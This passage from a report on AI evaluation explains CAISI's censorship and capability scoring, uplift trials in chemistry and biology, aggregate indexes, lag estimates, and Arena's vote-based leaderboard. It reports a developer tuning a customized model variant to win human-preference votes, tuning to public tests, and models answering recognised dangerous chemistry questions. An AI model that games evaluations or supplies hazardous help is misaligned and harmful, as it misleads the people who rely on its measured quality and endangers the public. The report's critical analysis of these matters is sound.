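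The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking explains that the score is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer agrees with. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. The difference is real in both languages, but "four times as many" sounds more dramatic than the gap a user writing in English would encounter, which is 5% against 2 or 3%.

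Language made an even bigger difference with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI found a score of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these scores cannot be compared with those for V3.1. A buyer whose customers write in Chinese would need the Chinese score, because an average over all languages would hide the problem.

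The measure counts agreement with particular claims, so a model that declines to discuss a sensitive event might score well. It also covers only one government's views. Fortune (2026) reported on a broader test by Meta's Oversight Board, which gave ten commercial models from American companies and DeepSeek identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The American models sometimes behaved as though those countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere. A low CCP score therefore doesn't establish that a model is free of political censorship.

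### Whether a model helps a novice

A model that knows a lot about dangerous chemistry may still add little risk if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* therefore recommends measuring the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools a person already has. For an individual user, this added risk is called the model's uplift.

NIST treats uplift studies separately from benchmarks in its November draft, SP 2400-801. An earlier draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that a computer can run without human participants. The two kinds of study produce different evidence, as a recent chemistry benchmark illustrates.

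Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts wrote its 600 questions, which are kept private and cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly 50% of the questions right on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also found that models usually answered even questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

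The second finding, about safeguards, is probably the more useful of the two for a developer. The accuracy figures measure how often models answer correctly. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company also wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get, but accuracy alone cannot establish this. If a novice with a search engine would get 60% of the questions right, a model that scores 67% adds at most seven points for someone who copies its answers. If the novice would get only 10% right, the model adds up to 57 points. Even a correct answer may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

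A controlled study deals with both problems by giving one group access to AI, withholding it from another, and comparing what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. They had to decide what to ask, judge whether the advice was right and carry it out by hand. A question set tests none of these skills.

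Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the success rate from 6.6%.

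The group with AI had better intermediate results. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the group did better at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the group succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical task, but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Overall, the models of mid-2025 probably helped somewhat, but the trial produced no evidence that they turned novices into competent virologists.

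The effect may be this small because laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. Alternatively, the models may have given bad advice, in which case better models would help more.

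In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task in which 12 people with AI had succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having requested the right materials, which suggested that most had failed because of poor manual skill. The notebooks showed that many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Those 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case 41% would be too high for the rest.

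The 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, and they handled badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But human studies take months to plan and run, and Hong and colleagues published their results half a year after the trial ended, by which time developers had released stronger models. Checking new models against the mistakes from an old trial is much faster, though it cannot show whether a new group of novices would succeed.

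## Combining many tests into one score and a gap in months

CAISI's main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that it lagged about eight months behind the frontier, but its performance relative to the frontier varied widely between benchmarks. In competition mathematics it was about level with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, while on PortBench it scored little more than half as much. To express the gap in months, CAISI first estimated a single ability score for each model, then checked when the frontier had reached DeepSeek's level. The choices made in each step can change the result by months.

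### How CAISI estimates ability

CAISI's method is a form of item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test takers are AI models and the questions are individual benchmark tasks. Model i has an ability θi, task j has a difficulty δj, and the probability that the model solves the task is

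p = σ(θi − δj) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θi − δj)))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance at an easier one. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. In May, those results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

If every model attempts the same tasks, this version of IRT ranks them in the same order as a (weighted) count of passed tasks, and passing a hard task counts no more than passing an easy one. The method is more useful when models have taken different tests, because it uses the estimated difficulty of each task to avoid penalizing models that faced harder ones. In May, GPT-5.4 mini had no ARC-AGI-2 score and DeepSeek V4 Pro had attempted only part of CTF-Archive, but CAISI could still place both on the scale.

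The results are easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula makes a model's odds on a task e^(θi − δj). Dividing model A's odds by model B's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θA − θB). Only differences in θ matter, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would change no probability. CAISI can therefore choose any zero and any unit. It stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds, which amounts to multiplying θ by about 174:

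ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

Chess Elo ratings use the same unit, and CAISI labels its scores "IRT-estimated Elo", although the models never play against each other. The table shows the May scores with their 95% margins of error. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Model | Score | Odds relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chance on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time |
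|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 | 43% |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, DeepSeek's odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

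These odds apply to single tasks, and the gap between two benchmark scores can look much smaller. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which both models almost always solve 67 and never solve 17. DeepSeek solves half of the other 16 and GPT-5.5 solves 93% of them, so the scores are 75 and 82. The actual scores on SWE-Bench Verified were close to this, with DeepSeek at 74 and GPT-5.5 at 81. Most benchmarks contain many tasks that are too easy or too hard to tell two models apart.

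DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is just within the combined margin of error, √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points. Even if the lead were real, DeepSeek would solve only 57% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 mini has an even chance of solving.

### What the assumptions can distort

The formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. Opus 4.6, 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, should therefore have about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task, whether in mathematics or hacking. CAISI's benchmark scores don't fit this. DeepSeek did at least as well as Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond, but it was 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Someone using the aggregate score to choose a model for mathematics would expect an advantage for Opus 4.6 that the mathematics scores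 don't show. CAISI partly addressed this in July by fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity.

The formula also treats all tasks as equally informative, since the chance of success rises with ability at the same rate on each. A task whose outcome depends largely on luck or an unreliable grader therefore counts as much as a well-made one. The formula doesn't allow for guessing either. A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of GPQA's four-option questions right, which makes weak models look somewhat more capable than they are but hardly affects frontier models. Contamination is a bigger worry, because the formula counts a memorized answer as ability. Finally, the formula is designed for pass-or-fail results, but PortBench gives partial credit, and CAISI has not explained how it handles that.

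In May, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The results table included only one abstract-reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. If the calculation also used only that one, it counted as much as all the mathematics benchmarks together.

Simple averages show roughly how much this matters. If each of the nine benchmarks in the table counts equally, DeepSeek was 4.8 percentage points behind Opus 4.6. If each domain counts equally, the gap grows to 7.7 points. Leaving out abstract reasoning, which CAISI dropped from its suite in July, reduces that to 5.3. CAISI's calculation is more complicated, but its weights must have a similar effect. None of these weightings is obviously wrong, since a reader who cares mainly about science could defend a different set from one who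 cares about cyberattacks.

The margins of error probably don't cover any of this. A margin of ±28 describes how precisely CAISI measured DeepSeek's position given its formula, benchmarks and weights. Another reasonable set of benchmarks could change the score by much more.

### The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes

Two other widely used aggregate indexes make these choices differently.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index stitches many of them together, and covered 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped to write, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index. The inputs are scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single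 tasks, and each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope lets benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the abstract-reasoning puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML. A point on Epoch's scale therefore does not change the odds by the same factor on every benchmark. A five-point lead roughly triples the odds on ARC-AGI but raises them by only half on WeirdML.

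Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The size of the steps between scores depends on the statistical model, so equal steps may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

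Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of tests that the company runs itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index does not use a statistical model to estimate difficulty, so a rise from 30% to 40% on one test counts as much as a rise from 85% to 95% on another with the same weight. In IRT the second rise would count for more, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.4, while the first multiplies them by 1.6.

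| | CAISI | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Results on individual tasks | Scores on whole benchmarks | Scores on nine evaluations |
| Weights | Equal by domain, then by benchmark (May 2026) | None set by hand; steep, consistent benchmarks have more influence | Set by the company, 5–15% per evaluation |
| Missing results | Estimates ability from the tasks attempted | Estimates capability from available scores, with a minimum of four between 10% and 90% | Retries failed requests up to 30 times; withholds results if failures persist and affect them |
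| Scale | 400 points mean tenfold odds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 | Weighted average |

The main practical difference is how the methods handle missing results. Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, provided that other models link them. If model A does better than B on one benchmark, and B does better than C on another, the calculation will tend to put A above C. The comparison then depends heavily on B, and on the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same general ability. A weighted average avoids this problem but needs a result for every model on every component, which is expensive when there are many models.

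The Artificial Analysis index also measures more than the ability to solve tasks. A low rate of hallucination, or false answers, counts for 5% of the index, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. Another 15% comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects scored with an Elo rating that is partly based on AI judges' comparisons of pairs of submissions. The company converts the rating into an index component by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 200 rating points adds 1.5 points to the index. The same lead would add twice as much if the company divided by 1,000.

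The weight given to each test can decide a close ranking. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on version 4.3 of its index. It had reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1 on one component, the document-reading test GDP.pdf. That test then had a 10% weight, so the lead gave GPT-6 Astra a 0.7-point advantage in the index. Version 5.0 halved the weight in October, which by itself would have reduced GPT-6 Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1's by about a third of a point.

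The version matters even more when comparing scores over time. Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 under version 4.1 in June, but 50 under version 4.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 in June, and its August update scored 36 in September. The update can hardly have made the model that much worse, so most of the drop must come from harder tests. Epoch's scores also change, but less. GPT-5 mini has 142.0 points on one Epoch page and 145.6 on another, probably because Epoch recalculates every model's score when it adds data or changes its method.

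In November 2026 the indexes largely agreed on which models ranked highest. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 points in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and six days later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The indexes had agreed less in late October, when Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first while Epoch's highest score was still GPT-6 Astra's 169. Only selected users had access to Carbon then, so Epoch may not have had the four usable scores it needs to rate a model.

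First place is also short-lived. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### From a score gap to a lag

A lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a later model of equal measured capability. CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5. CAISI also drew one trend line through the successive best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The American line reached a given level roughly eight months before the Chinese line.

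CAISI's scores allow a rough conversion from points to months. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the ±28 margin on DeepSeek's score equals only about two weeks, so measurement error accounts for little of the uncertainty about the lag.

How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading models improve. If American models had improved twice as fast, the same 460 points would have been a lag of little more than four months. The lag can therefore shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same.

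The rule for matching models can greatly change the measured gap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points in the data that Epoch AI used for a study of open-weight models. It fell between GPT-5 (150.0), which was more than eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. No frontier model had exactly its score, so the gap is eight months if an evaluator counts back to GPT-5, the last model Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, and five if the evaluator counts back to Gemini 3 Pro, which was still ahead.

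Epoch's study used a more elaborate rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index on many random samples of its benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months.

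This rule favors the open-weight model, especially when the data are noisy, so Epoch would have found a shorter lag if it had measured the same models less precisely. When it required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap over the period was 8 points, which Epoch likens to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the same data can support a lag of four, six or more than eight months.

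All these methods measure how long followers took to reach a level they have already reached, and don't predict how long they will need to match the current frontier. UK AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before those jumps. If open-weight models took ten months to match Mythos Preview, the measured lag would reflect those ten months only after they had matched it.

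### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the lag at roughly three to six months on reasoning benchmarks, where the model did better than GPT-5.2 and slightly worse than GPT-5.4. For agent tasks, the company claimed only that in internal tests the model approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published scores as showing a lag of only two months, which DeepSeek had never claimed. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months, while CAISI's own estimate was eight.

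The table compares the estimates. CAISI named matching models for GLM-5.2 but did not give the gap in months, so the two lags for that model come from release dates.

| Estimate | Model | Tasks | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
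| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | Many benchmarks | Varies by date | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
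| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3–6 months |

The two governments' results agree where they tested the same model on similar skills. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, and UK AISI did the same on its narrow tasks, which test one skill at a time. The institutes used different benchmarks, so this is fairly strong evidence for a lag of about four months on such tasks. UK AISI based its figure on 70 tasks for which it also had older results. The matches stayed the same when it ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

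The lag is longer on longer attacks. On The Last Ones, the cyber range that simulates a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release, so DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier must be more than seven months. That is above UK AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months and compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight. UK AISI treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

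UK AISI reports that the cyber lag has narrowed. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch found that the lag in general capability grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Both findings can be right, since they cover different skills and periods, and neither establishes a trend for AI as a whole.

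CAISI's estimated gap fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. Some of that drop may reflect rapid Chinese progress, but a change of benchmarks could also have contributed. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which DeepSeek had been furthest behind Opus 4.6. Outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2's leads over DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance. CAISI has not published estimates for both models on the same set of benchmarks, which would show how much of the drop came from the change.

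Epoch's four-month gap and CAISI's eight-month gap also differ for reasons unrelated to the matching rule. Epoch compares open-weight with closed models from any country, whereas CAISI compares Chinese with American ones. Epoch also suspects that its estimate is too low. It cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. It also can't count the stronger models that leading companies have not released.

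Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the smallest gap, describing the one between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7%, with 1,503 points to 1,464 on Arena, which scores models from users' votes. The percentage means little, because the zero of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the rankings and predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. On the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That may be a fair description of how similar the models seem in conversation, but it doesn't measure how many months apart they are. It is also compatible with a lag, since a model can be eight months behind on long programming tasks and still write answers that people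 like nearly as much.

Some critics reject any single figure for the gap. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), published eleven days before CAISI's figure, argued that one number hides which capabilities the open models cover. DeepSeek's results support this, because its eight-month lag comes mostly from CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The lag for mathematics and science alone would have been much shorter.

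That raises the suspicion that CAISI picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. CAISI says it fixed its suite in advance, but such a suite can still favour one side, for example if its designers already know roughly what each country's models are good at. DeepSeek had also reported benchmarks that suited its model, so neither list is a neutral sample.

CAISI's list has one clear advantage because two of the three benchmarks behind the gap are held-out, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them. But DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so contamination of the other benchmarks can explain only part of the difference between the lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro also seems weaker at some kinds of work, and the size of the gap depends on how much weight that work gets. In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method. If it included the task-by-task results,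 readers could apply their own weights and see how much the eight-month gap would change.

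## Rankings built from users' votes

Arena ranks models by users' votes rather than by benchmarks. Visitors to its website ask whatever they like, two models answer, and the visitors vote on which answer is better. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run by a research group called LMSYS, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

### From votes to scores

The site picks the two models and hides their names, so users can't simply vote for a favourite company. They see the answers side by side and can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names.

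Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares this use to ranking sports teams. Each AI model has a strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. On a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds, this becomes

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

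If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.125), or about 0.75, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.75, or 57%. The other model still wins 43 of every 100 votes in which the user picks a side. With a 100-point lead, A wins 64% of those votes.

The method works like item response theory, with opponents in place of tasks. It can therefore compare two models that were never matched directly if both were matched against the same opponents. It gives each model a single strength score for all requests, but Arena also publishes separate rankings for areas such as coding and medicine, where the order may differ.

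A score's precision depends mainly on the number of votes. Against well-measured opponents of equal strength, n decided votes give a standard error of about 347/√n points. That is about 11 points for a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, and 3.5 points for one with 10,000. Two new models with 1,000 votes each would have to be about 31 points apart for the gap to be twice its standard error. Arena publishes confidence intervals and shows ties where they overlap, so a model's exact place within a group of tied models means little.

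### What the votes measure

The scores depend on who votes and what they ask, and most requests are not very demanding. When Arena introduced a leaderboard for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A company whose staff mostly ask specialist questions may learn more from the expert leaderboard than from the overall one.

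Voters can also miss factual errors. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The figure depends on Surge's own judgement, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its paid experts are worth the money. Arena accepts that checking facts is slow and that votes may not reflect accuracy. In July 2026 it added an optional ranking that combines votes with checks of the models' factual claims, but the default ranking still leaves those checks out.

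A vote on a chat answer also gives little evidence of whether a model can work for hours without losing track of the task. It doesn't test safety either, because a user who asks for something dangerous may well vote for the model that provides it.

Another possible problem is that voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The researchers also found the rise when they followed individual voters, identified by network address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it.

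In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decided votes stayed flat. This supports Arena's method, which relies on comparisons. It also means that users' complaints about a model getting worse are weak evidence that it has changed. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

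### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a developer could gain votes by training a model to write more and use more bullet points. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and list items to the Bradley–Terry formula, then estimates each one's effect on votes together with the models' strengths.

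Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes for that reason. The plain formula gives it a 35-point lead. If longer answers have a similar advantage in other pairings, the adjusted formula attributes the lead to length and gives the two models the same score.

On hard prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest and raised Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to third. It had become the normal setting by August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

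The adjusted score estimates which model users would prefer if both wrote equally long answers with the same formatting. This is useful for comparing content, but the adjustment can overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it includes something the user needed, and the formula treats that extra length the same as padding. The 2024 version also did not adjust for flattery or a confident tone.

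Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and entered one of them, Maverick, on the leaderboard. The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different version from the one people could download. According to Surge, it answered the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

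In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version and said that it was updating its rules. The votes may have been sound, but users were voting on a model that the public couldn't get, so more votes would not have shown how the downloadable version ranked.

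### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Arena's practices more generally. It was written by researchers from Cohere's research lab, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Cohere develops models that compete on the leaderboard. The researchers found that a few developers had tested many private variants of their models and could choose which scores to publish. Meta had tested 27 in the period before Llama 4.

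Reporting only the highest score from several variants of a model overstates its quality, even if all the variants are equally good, just as reporting only the most effective of 31 hijacking attacks can exaggerate a model's weakness. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores is expected to be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the score would be about 20 points too high, which would predict that the model wins about 53% of votes against an identical model.

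| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, about 1,200 votes each (error 10 points) | About 3,000 votes each (error 6.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

If the variants really differ, part of the gain is real. If their true scores also have a spread of 10 points, the best of 27 should score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that would come from being better at winning votes on Arena. But a developer who repeats the process many times may end up with a model that suits Arena's voters and is no more useful for anything else, and collecting more votes can't correct that.

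The researchers also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from Arena and OpenAI 20.4%. A developer can use the data to learn what Arena's users ask and which answers they like. In an experiment, training on it improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena. The researchers also argued that retiring models makes the rankings less reliable. New models can no longer face a retired one, so its score depends on old votes about a different mix of requests.

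### Arena's reply

Arena answered that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a fair answer to the charge of secret favours, but a company that can afford to build 27 variants still has an advantage.

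The two sides disagree less about the size of the selection effect than their statements suggested. Arena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, not far from the 14 in the table. It rightly rejected a chart showing gains of more than 100 points, because the chart came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen error. For luck alone to add 100 points to the best of 27 variants, each score would need an error of about 50 points, which corresponds to fewer than 50 votes each.

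Arena also argued that the effect disappears as new votes arrive, and the arithmetic supports this. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, pooling those votes with 2,000 new ones reduces the excess to about 7.5 points, and pooling them with 10,000 reduces it to about two. The excess is mostly a problem in the days after a model's release, when the model gets the most attention.

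The researchers had also submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could be chance. But a developer who did the same and published only the higher score would still have gained 15 points.

Arena objected that the 112% figure came from ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. That is correct, but Arena has since produced better evidence that its data is valuable. In October 2026, it reported that training on five million of its votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard (Arena, 2026). This result is limited to images, and the votes were only part of the method, but it is now hard to dismiss the worry that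 developers with more Arena data can climb the leaderboard faster.

### The rules in late 2026

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow the practice at the centre of the criticism. Developers can test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw any variant. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the developers. The rules don't require anyone to disclose how many variants came before the published one. Up to 80% of comparisons may include an unreleased model.

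Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the mark once enough fresh votes have come in. In its earlier reply to critics, Arena had promised to label scores only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes.

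Other rules would make it harder to repeat the Llama 4 episode. A developer who wants a score published before the general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Developers can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) for their public models. The current text no longer mentions this option.

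### Manipulated votes

Research has found that vote-based leaderboards can be manipulated if they lack safeguards (The Next Web, 2026). The obvious method is to find out which answer comes from the favoured model and always vote for it. Only about 300 extra wins would add 10 points to the score of a model that had won half of its 10,000 decided votes. A 2026 study by Huang and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

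Arena removes votes from conversations in which the user tries to learn a model's identity, for example by asking its name. These were less than 4% of votes in July 2025. It also limits how often the same prompt can count, which removed roughly another 10%, and since September 2025 it has excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters should stop crude attempts to manipulate the rankings, but a patient voter who recognizes a model by its writing style and sometimes votes against it to avoid detection would be much harder to catch.

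### The business and the newer leaderboards

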